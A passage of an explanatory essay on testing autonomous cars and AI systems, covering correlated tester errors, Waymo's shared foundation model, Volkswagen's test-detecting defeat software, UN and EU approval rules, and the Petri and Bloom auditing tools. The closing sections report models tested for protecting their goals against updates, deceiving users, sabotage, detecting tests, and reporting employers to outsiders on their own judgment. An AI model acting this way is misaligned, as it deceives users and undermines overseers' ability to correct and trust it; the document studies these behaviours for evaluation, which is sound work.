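Li and colleagues conclude that testing cannot currently give strong enough guarantees, and that developers should design autopilots to behave consistently so that fewer tests are needed. Their standard is about one failure per 100 million hours. Mobileye's researchers assumed that human driving leads to one death per million hours, so if a failure means a death, the standard is 100 times stricter than the human rate. A regulator that wanted a car to be somewhat safer than a human driver would need much less evidence, though still more than a list of passed tests.

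The value of a clean result depends on the tester's detection rate. Suppose a regulator thinks a new software version has a 50% chance of having a serious fault, and the tester finds nothing. If the tester catches 90% of such faults, the chance that one remains falls to about 9%. But the 90% estimate is based on 20 planted faults, and across its 95% interval the remaining chance ranges from about 1% to 24%. The calculation also assumes that real faults are no harder to catch than planted ones. If the tester catches only half of the real ones, the chance that a serious fault remains is one in three.

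## What if the tester shares the tested system's errors, or the system is built to pass the test?

Suppose a regulator's tester misses 5% of the faults in a driving system, and the regulator adds another tester with the same miss rate. If the two miss faults independently, both will miss the same fault 5% of 5% of the time, or 0.25%. If their misses are correlated, the joint rate is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

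where p is each tester's miss rate and r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.6% of faults. The extra tester has still nearly halved the number that get through. But a regulator who assumed independence would expect two or three faults in every 1,000 to escape, when the real number was about 26.

### Programs that fail together

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.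 The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran a million more.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and another 17 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed.

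About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that people may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. They did not blame the specification. Having students at two universities write the programs did not prevent shared faults, since all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

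A 28th program served as the test oracle, supplying the correct answers. Knight and Leveson acknowledge that if all 28 programs had the same fault, no test would have revealed it. Such a fault would not have threatened their conclusion, because it would have meant that the programs shared even more faults than the tests found. It is a bigger problem for a robot tester, whose purpose is to show that few faults remain.

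The programs were short and students wrote them, so the tenfold excess may not carry over to other software. But programs written by AI also fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies. In a million tests of the 48 programs that passed the initial check, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, though one very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average. Nearly a third of the possible trios still failed, typically on a little over 400 inputs each, as happens when two of the three share a fault.

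Using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs written by different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all five.

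Models that judge other models have a similar weakness. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake. A regulator therefore can't assume that better AI will make testers more independent.

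These experiments measured language models, so their numbers don't apply directly to cars. But shared software can distort driving tests too, as it did in a benchmark called NAVSIM. NAVSIM doesn't penalize a driving program for some failures if a reference drive fails in the same way. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) found that a numerical error in the code that processes the drives made reference drives fail when they should not have. Driving programs then received undeserved credit, and some rankings reversed.

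### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo deliberately builds its driving software and its testing tools from the same large AI model. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explained that this model, the Waymo Foundation Model, is the basis for its Driver, its Simulator and its Critic. Waymo adapts the model into a large "teacher" model for each of the three jobs. It then trains smaller "student" models to imitate the teachers, because the teachers are too big to run in a car or to simulate and judge hundreds of millions of miles.

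This arrangement has advantages. All three tools benefit from the same data and from any improvement to the foundation model. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layout, which Waymo uses to check the Driver's plans, run simulations efficiently and give the Critic something definite to assess. And a critic has to understand traffic well to notice subtle mistakes, so a weak one built from scratch could easily do worse.

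In the opening example, a correlation of 0.5 means that the added tester misses just over half of the faults that the other one misses. An unrelated tester would be the worse choice only if it missed more than about half of all faults. If the real correlation is only 0.1, the related tester misses about 15% of the faults that the other misses, and a good related tester may well beat a mediocre independent one. The case for Waymo's design therefore depends on how large the correlation is, which somebody would have to measure.

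The earlier example of people pushing bicycles shows how testing could miss a common-cause failure. If the foundation model had learned from very few recordings of them, the Driver might recognise one too late, the Simulator might rarely generate one, and the Critic might not flag a near miss, so more simulated miles would not reveal the problem.

One of Waymo's two main protections against this is the onboard layer that checks every proposed path. Waymo calls this layer independent, but its independence depends on its inputs. Waymo's December account says that the foundation model produces "signals for trajectory validation" as well as the paths themselves, but does not explain how far the layer relies on those signals. If the layer used the Driver's list of detected objects, it would approve a path through a pedestrian the Driver had failed to detect. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026)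 warns that monitors and planners may share sensors, internal representations or even clocks, and recommends stating any assumption of independence explicitly and testing what happens when information degrades.

The other protection is Waymo's cycle of retraining on data from its fleet, which is valuable because real roads don't share the model's mistakes. But the Critic both picks out the problems in those data and confirms that they have been fixed. Waymo has to learn of any mistake the Critic can't recognise in some other way, such as from a crash, a rider's complaint or a human reviewer. Waymo does use feedback from riders and communities, but that feedback could still leave out near misses that nobody notices.

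Two prominent critics think the dependence on simulated data goes too far. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Koopman asks, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Cummings objects to using simulated data both to build and to validate the AI models that simulate the world. Waymo answered that over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars were in a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers would have been. If that comparison is fair, shared errors have not stopped Waymo from building a car that is much safer than a human driver where it operates. But the crash record combines many software versions and does not show what share of the next version's faults the Critic will catch.

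### How to tell whether errors are shared

Planting faults, as described in the previous section, provides half of the necessary measurement. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes comparing two miss rates, one for faults that the developer's system produces by itself and one for faults that somebody else has planted. The paper is about AI that writes, defends and attacks software, but the same ratio would work for driving:

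ratio = miss rate on the system's own faults / miss rate on independently planted faults

If a critic misses 10 of 200 planted faults (5%) but 25 of 100 real faults in the driving software (25%), the ratio of its miss rate on real faults to its miss rate on planted ones is 5. A ratio of 1 indicates that the critic's errors are independent of the software's, and a higher one suggests shared blind spots.

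A fair sample of real faults is hard to get. Faults found through road crashes overrepresent what the critic misses, because they had already got past it, and faults the critic flagged have the opposite bias. A better method would be for people to watch randomly chosen drives without knowing the critic's verdict and list the mistakes they see.

A high ratio could also mean that the software's own faults are subtler than the planted ones. Running an unrelated critic on both sets of faults would help to separate the two explanations. If it also missed 25% of the real faults, those faults would probably be hard to spot, whereas a miss rate of only 5% would make the common origin the more likely cause. Ghanem points out, though, that models from different companies often learn from much the same data, so the critic may be only partly unrelated.

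Impressive detection rates usually cover only planted flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 security flaws the organisers had planted in real software. They also found 18 flaws nobody had known about. These results are strong evidence that automated testers are useful, but little evidence of how well a tester would find flaws written by a related model. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models from one family fail in the same ways when they build, defend and test the same software. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives a comparable figure for its Critic.

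### Emissions tests and driving to the test

A tester that shares none of a system's errors can still be fooled if the system is designed to pass its test. For example, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. The agency issued its first notice of violation in September 2015.

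The software could recognise the test because the procedure was regular. According to the notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the clues included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A simulated driving test could provide clues too, such as unnaturally clean camera images or a map that never changes. Language models can also detect that they are being tested, a problem covered in a later section.

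A driving system can become fitted to a test without anyone trying to cheat. Suppose a regulator publishes 100 scenarios, and a developer tries 20 versions of its software that would each pass 90% of such scenarios in the long run. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will pass about 95. If the developer chooses that version, its score will be about five points too high, because it would still pass only about 90 of 100 new scenarios.

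Repairing failures one by one can have a larger effect. If the pedestrian in a published scenario always steps out 30 metres ahead of the vehicle, engineers may adjust the software until it handles 30 metres perfectly, without checking 25 or 35. Each repair raises the score without any cheating, but the score gradually becomes a measure of how well the software handles the listed scenarios instead of how well it drives on the road.

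If the training allows it, machine learning can produce a system that passes the test by a shortcut. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a "target point shortcut" that earlier researchers found in driving models. The models were given route points to follow and learned to steer straight for the nearest one instead of following the shape of the road. This often worked but failed at junctions. Nobody designed the models to do this, but it was enough to do well in training.

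Waymo's arrangement carries a similar risk. It trains the Driver partly by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, rewarding and penalizing its actions, and the Critic helps run this process. If the Critic fails to detect some kind of bad driving, training may make that driving more common because the Driver isn't penalized for it. The Critic would then be a poor test of the new version's safety. A regulator would get a more reliable assessment from a grader that wasn't used in the training.

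### Fixed tests or varied ones?

Fixed tests have important advantages. Every company faces the same pedestrian at the same distance, and the regulator can compare this year's cars with last year's. A company that fails can repeat the test and appeal if the regulator made a mistake, which matters because simulated tests can include impossible situations and faulty scoring.

Foretellix's *Bridging AV verification and AV regulation* argues against relying on small fixed sets of tests, because these sets miss unusual cases and companies may optimise for them. Foretellix sells software for generating scenarios, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the emissions case supports it. The company also points out that even a fixed test rarely stays the same for different cars. If the tested car slows down early, a vehicle meant to cut in just ahead of it may end up far away, so the test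 no longer contains a dangerous cut-in.

Foretellix would define each scenario in two ways, as instructions for creating the situation and as a rule for recognising whether it occurred. Two cars could then face slightly different cut-ins, and the regulator would count only those that fit the definition. Foretellix also wants regulators to supplement their own limited tests by auditing each company's testing plan, its coverage reports and a random selection from perhaps a billion simulated runs. This would make gaming harder, although the regulator would still have to trust that the company's simulator is accurate and that it has handed over complete records.

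Varied tests can be unfair because a system may pass or fail by luck. Suppose the regulator draws 100 scenarios at random and requires 85 passes. A system that would pass 90% of all scenarios has about a 4% chance of failing the test, while one that would pass only 80% has about a 13% chance of passing it. With 10,000 scenarios and the same 85% pass mark, both chances are close to zero. Random selection is therefore much fairer in simulation, where the regulator can easily add another thousand runs, than on a test track.

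The scenarios have to stay secret only until the company has submitted its software, so secrecy need not conflict with Townsend's demand in Future Tense that testing take place in public, where outsiders can spot errors. A regulator could publish the scenario generator, the test oracle and the pass mark in advance. Once the company had handed over a version it could no longer change, the regulator would draw the random numbers that determine the scenarios and publish them with the results. Anyone with access to the same software could then replay every run, as engineers replayed the near-collisions found in the aircraft tests.

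This wouldn't stop a company from fitting its software to patterns in the generator's scenarios. If simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway across the road, a car that ignores that possibility will pass every scenario drawn. The regulator would therefore have to hold back some scenario types or regularly add new ones, and explain them afterwards. It could also compare a car's results on old and new scenarios of similar difficulty, since a large drop would suggest that the developer had fitted the software to the old ones. The EPA took a similar step after Volkswagen's defeat devices were discovered. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the agency told manufacturers it was adding evaluations to look for such devices.

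### Who checks the checker?

If a robot tester needs another program to check it, that program may need checking too. The Etzionis raise this problem in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. They answer that humans should have the final say over both the working systems and their AI Guardians, and that all of these should have an off switch. That makes humans responsible, but they can't inspect everything the software does. At 25 miles an hour, ten billion simulated miles amount to 400 million hours of driving, which would take one reviewer about 200,000 years of full-time work.

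People can also pick up the machine's mistakes. Ghanem notes that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check. Human reviewers are more useful if they judge a random sample of drives before seeing the machine's verdicts. Ghanem would also let only people decide what the specification should require, because every machine check relies on the specification and none can show that it is right.

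Another answer is to make the checker simple enough for people to understand completely, as with the Etzionis' circuit breaker. A short program that checks the distance to the car ahead is far easier to verify than a neural network, but it protects only against the dangers it measures. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found in simulation that conventional safety monitors did not detect faulty high-level commands, because a car can keep a safe distance from everything while following a plan that makes its journey impossible. *Causal Scene Narration* notes that monitors based on distances and speeds are not designed to detect when a driving model has misinterpreted a direction or hallucinated an object.

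A regulator could instead commission a separate tool from people unconnected to the developer. Knight and Leveson's results show that this will not make errors fully independent, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. Partial independence can still help a lot, as long as the regulator doesn't multiply the two miss rates together. Using different methods is likely to help more than using different companies, because two companies' neural networks may have learned from similar recordings, while a physics calculation or a track test doesn't rely on what a neural network learned from its training data.

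Some results can be checked without trusting the tool that produced them. If a search program reports that a car hits a pedestrian, engineers can replay the scenario in another simulator or recreate it on a track. They can also use a small, well-understood program to check a mathematical proof line by line, though the proof shows only that the system meets the stated requirement under the stated assumptions. Companies most want regulators to accept a report that the search found no failures, but engineers can't check that report the same way because it contains no scenario to replay.

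Real crashes are the check that depends least on software, provided that someone other than the developer verifies the count. They accumulate slowly and people may get hurt, but a regulator does not have to wait for deaths. It could require companies to predict the rate of minor collisions for each new version before release. If a company predicted two per million miles and the fleet drove four million miles in a week, there should be about eight. If the prediction were right, the chance of 20 or more would be about one in 4,000, so a count of 20 would give the regulator good reason to doubt the test results after one week. An accurate prediction would be weaker evidence about fatal crashes, which may have different causes.

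## What do regulators require today, and do they run AI testers of their own?

Regulators mostly require manufacturers to test their own automated driving systems, and the regulators then check the evidence. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's forum for vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules that work this way. The rules allow an authority to run its own tests but leave most of the simulation to the manufacturer.

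### Two sets of rules

The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Industry representatives told the forum that the technical provisions of the two texts are fully harmonised, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of vehicle-regulation documents.

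Reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after adoption, which would have been July 2026. But according to the official treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General only sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to member countries on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027.

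The GTR, by contrast, does not bind any carmaker until a government puts it into national law. Twelve members, including the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, established it by consensus on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start the process of adopting some or all of the text, and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot. Regulation No. 185 doesn't automatically put driverless cars on the road either. Countries still have to issue the approvals, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out.

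### What a manufacturer has to show

Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers. Both texts require:

- **A safety management system.** These are the company's procedures for controlling risks from design through to retirement, and they are subject to audit.
- **Tests** in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.
- **A safety case** that uses the results to argue that the system can perform the whole driving task safely.
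- **Monitoring after release.** The manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical events and report periodically on wider trends.

The law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the GTR does not prescribe a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that both texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

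The general standard is that the system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". Two organisations told NHTSA that this standard is too vague to measure. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, wants objective criteria so that the agency can hold companies to them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers and developers of autonomous vehicles, argues that researchers have not yet established a measurable benchmark, and would prefer performance measures tied to particular scenarios.

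They have a point, because a slower simulated driver can turn a fail into a pass, as in the earlier motorway example. Two manufacturers could therefore claim to meet the same legal standard while using quite different simulated drivers.

The rules are more exact about what the car must record. Amendments that the forum adopted with the GTR require the car to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 17 mph, the speed of the Waymo car in Santa Monica, a car travels about 53 metres in seven seconds. An investigator with such a recording could see how the car approached the queue outside the school as well as how quickly it braked, which is what the dispute over that crash is largely about.

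### Checking a simulator, step by step

If a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show, for example, that its car stops for pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, it must also show that its simulation toolchain is credible.

**Scope and limits.** The June amendments require the manufacturer to document what each toolchain is for and identify its limitations. Here, the scope might be emergency braking from 50 km/h on dry streets in daylight. The documented limitations might include a tyre model that nobody has checked on wet roads and a simulated camera that does not reproduce glare. Simulations in the rain would then add nothing to the safety case, however many the manufacturer ran.

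The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the credibility rules are "extremely prescriptive" and in places even cover the qualifications of the people who use the toolchain. But those people do affect the results, since an inexperienced tester might count a run in the CARLA simulator as a pass when the simulator never placed the pedestrian.

**Comparison with physical tests.** In the simulation, the car stops in 20.7 metres. Suppose engineers repeat the test 20 times on a track and the real car needs 22.1 metres on average. The simulator then underestimates the stopping distance by 1.4 metres, and the engineers must correct the simulated brakes or add 1.4 metres to the simulator's results.

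The average isn't enough, because real stops vary. If the track results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, about one stop in 44 will be more than 1.2 metres longer than average. A cautious manufacturer would therefore claim only that the car can stop for pedestrians who appear at least 23.3 metres ahead. The original simulator would also pass the car at 21, 22 and 23 metres, but those passes aren't good evidence. The 1.2-metre margin doesn't carry over to other speeds or surfaces, where braking may vary more.

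Regulators have not agreed on how large such margins should be. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have used Regulation No. 185 as the basis for a proposal to let manufacturers replace physical tests with virtual ones under other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a workshop on the idea, which left several matters open. They include levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins, and the qualifications that authorities and their technical services need. (A technical service is a testing body that an authority designates to do assessments for it.)

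Finally, the assessor can check the manufacturer's results by running its own tests, which the rules call confirmatory tests. How much the assessor learns from them depends on who picks the scenarios and whose simulator runs them.

### Who chooses the tests?

The manufacturer chooses and runs the scenarios for its safety case. The authority reviews the results and can ask for more. A guidance document is meant to explain how this works in practice, but it was still a draft when the forum adopted the rules. The proposals for it differ on how independent the assessor should be.

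The European Commission proposed in April 2026 that assessors choose confirmatory scenarios based on the system's design, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the tests could be virtual if the toolchain could handle them, and could take place inside, at the edge of or outside the domain. Tests outside the domain can show whether the car detects that it should not be driving.

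SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed a smaller role for the assessor. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor that noticed a missing scenario would tell the manufacturer, which would supply further evidence under an agreed procedure. In a related proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE describes confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests. Under this approach, the assessor could influence what the manufacturer tests but would have less freedom to look for failures itself.

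Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers disagreements over test results. If a confirmatory test seems to show a fault, the manufacturer repeats the test. If it gets the same result, it develops a remedy. If not, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. That is fair to a manufacturer whose car failed because of a badly placed dummy. But a single repeat can easily miss an intermittent fault, so the sensible next step would be to run the test many more times.

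The chance of catching false passes also depends on the number of confirmatory tests. Suppose a manufacturer reports 100,000 simulated passes and the assessor repeats 50 of them, chosen at random. If 2% of the reported passes are wrong, the assessor has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 5%, and raising it to 95% would take roughly 3,000 repeats. At the pace of the GoMentum track tests, 3,000 runs would take eight people 60 working days for one scenario type.

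An authority that wants to find rare failures therefore needs simulation, preferably with a program that searches for them. If it borrows the manufacturer's simulator, it can discover a missing scenario or a misreported result, but its tests will reproduce any error in the simulated brakes. Simulation works best alongside a modest number of track tests, which can reveal that kind of error because it affects every run.

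### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It requires a safety management system, data on the vehicles in use, and documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. It also sets parameters of traffic scenarios for manufacturers and authorities, and criteria for judging results from simulation tools. Approval authorities or their technical services carry out the assessment.

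This is close to the UN approach, but the EU originally limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which took effect in March 2026, is a step toward removing that limit for valet parking and adds safety requirements and a list of tests for that purpose. The limit still applies to robotaxis.

The parking rules are stricter and more specific than the UN's general standard. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, including ones that cut in or cross. At 30 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and then slows by 7 metres per second each second needs about nine metres to stop. If a child could step out from between parked cars five metres ahead, the car could be going no faster than about 20 km/h to stop in time, or about 10 km/h if the gap were two metres ahead. Because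 the rule is absolute, the car has to slow down before it can see any danger. Koopman says most comparisons with human drivers ignore this kind of caution.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to a looser rule in the GTR, that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It argues that every driving system is limited by blocked sensors, unpredictable people and the distance a vehicle needs to stop. The objection is reasonable on a motorway, where driving slowly enough to avoid every possible collision would make the road useless, but it is weaker in a car park, where an extra minute matters little.

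The manufacturer and the approval authority divide responsibility for the parking tests. The regulation lists basic scenarios, such as a car giving way as it leaves its space. The manufacturer selects the ones relevant to its system, but the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand additional scenarios.

The manufacturer can influence several of the tests through one definition. These tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies its size. Testers then place an object of that size in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or just below a ramp. If the system couldn't detect anything smaller than a standing adult, the manufacturer could specify an adult, and the car might pass without being tested on anything as small as a crouching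 child. The authority can prevent this through its pass criteria or by adding a test, but only if somebody there notices the problem.

### Libraries, generators and judges

Neither the UN nor the EU rules require an authority to own an AI tester. People who say regulators already have one may mean something simpler. A scenario library stores situations that people have already described or recorded. An automated generator creates new situations and may search for those that cause failures. An AI judge decides whether the car behaved acceptably. An authority could use a library without any AI, or run a generator and leave every verdict to a human.

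**Libraries** are the most common of these. The EU's list of parking tests is a small library written into law. The University of Warwick's Safety Pool is a shared database of scenarios for testing automated vehicles. A library can help a regulator notice what a manufacturer has left out, but someone still has to select the tests, adapt them to the car and run them.

**Generators** exist in publicly funded research. The Mcity driving test, a university research method, is probably the closest match to Townsend's robot tester, but a car does not have to pass it before going on sale.

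Automated judges are rarer. The reference driver models in UN Regulation No. 157 are basic robot regulators, but they use fixed formulas and do not learn. Waymo's AI Critic is much more sophisticated, but a manufacturer owns it.

National practice is similar. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives approval authorities guidance on interpreting the 2022 regulation, including how to assess a virtual toolchain. An authority could use that guidance to check a manufacturer's simulator without having one of its own.

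The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Britain also helped write the proposal on virtual testing, and Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help make deployment possible there. The Act sets a standard for the vehicle but leaves the government to decide how much of the testing to do itself.

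China helped lead work on the GTR and is basing its own regulation on the draft. Its representative said in January 2026 that the national version would contain additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The extra detail could make tests easier to automate, but it doesn't show who will run the tests.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA relies on enforcement and defect investigations once the vehicles are on the road. Because the agency does not approve vehicles beforehand, it does not need a tester for that purpose. Its main source of evidence is the incident reports that companies must file, and it has applied to renew this reporting requirement with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

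The UN forum also has a working group on AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group is collecting literature on vehicle safety systems that use AI, defining terms, listing uses, and writing a reference document that it plans to submit in June 2027. None of these tasks involves building an AI tester. A separate group will discuss end-to-end driving systems at a meeting in The Hague in December 2026, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. In these systems, one AI model handles everything from sensor data to steering.

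Some authorities or technical services may run simulations or generators on their own initiative, since the rules allow it. But the UN and EU rules show no sign of the publicly owned system that Townsend proposed.

### Who should own the tester?

The 2018 essay wanted government software to take over much of the work that manufacturers still do:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | EU valet parking | United States |
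|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the scenarios? | Manufacturer; the authority can ask for more | Manufacturer, from a legal list; the authority can add others | Manufacturer |
| Who runs most of the simulations? | Manufacturer | Manufacturer, if it uses them | Manufacturer |
| Who sets the pass mark? | Manufacturer argues for one in its safety case; the authority reviews it | Approval authority | Federal standards for the vehicle, but no driving test |
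| Who decides before sale? | Approval authority | Approval authority | Manufacturer |

The best argument for leaving the tests to manufacturers is that they know how their sensors fail and have recordings from their own fleets. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess a system across the full range of real situations. Governments seem to share some of this concern, since the question of authorities' qualifications is still unresolved.

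An authority's expertise matters even more where other countries recognise its approvals. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad, and the British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A mistake by one poorly staffed authority could therefore spread to other countries. This is a reason to strengthen authorities, or have several share a tester, rather than give up on independent testing.

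Simulators are also expensive. Each one needs engineers, computers, and physical tests for every new vehicle, so it would be wasteful for every country to build its own. A 2023 article in *AI & Society* predicted that authorities would rely on the industry's tools for this reason. But the most expensive part to duplicate is the model of each car's sensors and brakes. A scenario generator can work for many manufacturers, so a group of countries could own one jointly and run it on simulators that the manufacturers supply.

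Access is harder to arrange. An authority needs the software version that will go into the cars, a way to connect it to the tests, and complete records of the results. The Alliance worries about confidential business information, but methods like adaptive stress testing partly address that concern because they don't need a system's source code. An authority could also send scenarios to a manufacturer's secure computers and receive the results, although it would need physical tests to confirm that the manufacturer had run the right software.

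The argument against leaving everything to manufacturers is that their safety claims need an independent check. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to evaluate safety cases itself or require independent experts to do so, because safety cases could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance replies that third-party review doesn't remove the subjectivity from a judgement about a company's procedures. That may be true, but an outsider can instead generate a scenario that the manufacturer didn't choose and see whether the car crashes.

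Regulators could begin with a test that needs little access to the software. In a 2024 survey by Consumer Reports, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to check that autonomous vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human would. Public support is not evidence that such a test would work. A regulator could run one on a track, using the car's real sensors and dummies of different sizes in different light. This would test perception, the part of driving that many simulators handle worst.

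Independent data after release would help too. Consumer Reports wants companies to report both their crashes and the miles they drive with the system engaged. A fleet with 20 crashes may be safer than one with ten if it has driven four times as far. Without the mileage, an authority can't check the crash rate that a manufacturer's simulator predicted.

Townsend also wanted the rules themselves to be open to outsiders, and the UN process has come closer to this part of his proposal. Its drafts and minutes are public, and advocacy groups can take part. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of other road users. The draft already described animals' behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to consider the proposal further, and the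 working group expects to prepare at least two rounds of amendments to the rules by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

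## Does the approach carry over to AI models and software agents?

Generating tests carries over well, but judging the results and turning them into an estimate of risk are much harder than with cars. AI developers already use one language model to test another, which may be a chatbot or an agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages). These auditing models, unlike the Etzionis' AI Guardians, invent situations and test other models in them, as a robot tester does with a car.

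### One model tests another

The open-source tool described in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) starts from a short written instruction. In one example, the tested model advises a wealth management firm. The client files include a notice that the firm will update the model tomorrow to favour high-risk investments for every client, because these investments earn higher fees. The researcher wants to know whether the model will try to protect its current goals.

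A second model, the auditor, sets this up by writing the tested model's instructions, playing the partner who asks for advice, and making up the contents of each file the tested model opens. If the tested model refuses to take part, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach, much as the aircraft search replayed an encounter up to a chosen moment. A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user. In driving terms, the instruction is a scenario template, the auditor is a robot tester, and the judge is the test oracle.

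Petri explores a wide range of behaviours. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool from December 2025 that measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. A model studies a description of the behaviour, then writes many scenarios that might bring it out. The model plays the users and tools in each scenario, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

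For Petri's first trial, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran 111 instructions on 14 models from several companies. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, giving each tested model 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied as the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic called concerning. Bloom's first trial covered 16 models and four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction, in about 19,000 conversations. Gupta and colleagues say the tests took only a few days to devise and generate.

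### Nobody agrees on what a crash is

It is clear whether two cars have collided, but people can disagree about whether a model has misbehaved. In Petri's trial, some models discovered apparent wrongdoing by their employer and tried to report it to outsiders. Some people might approve, but Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current models, which often misunderstand what they see. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though this was harmless according to the files.

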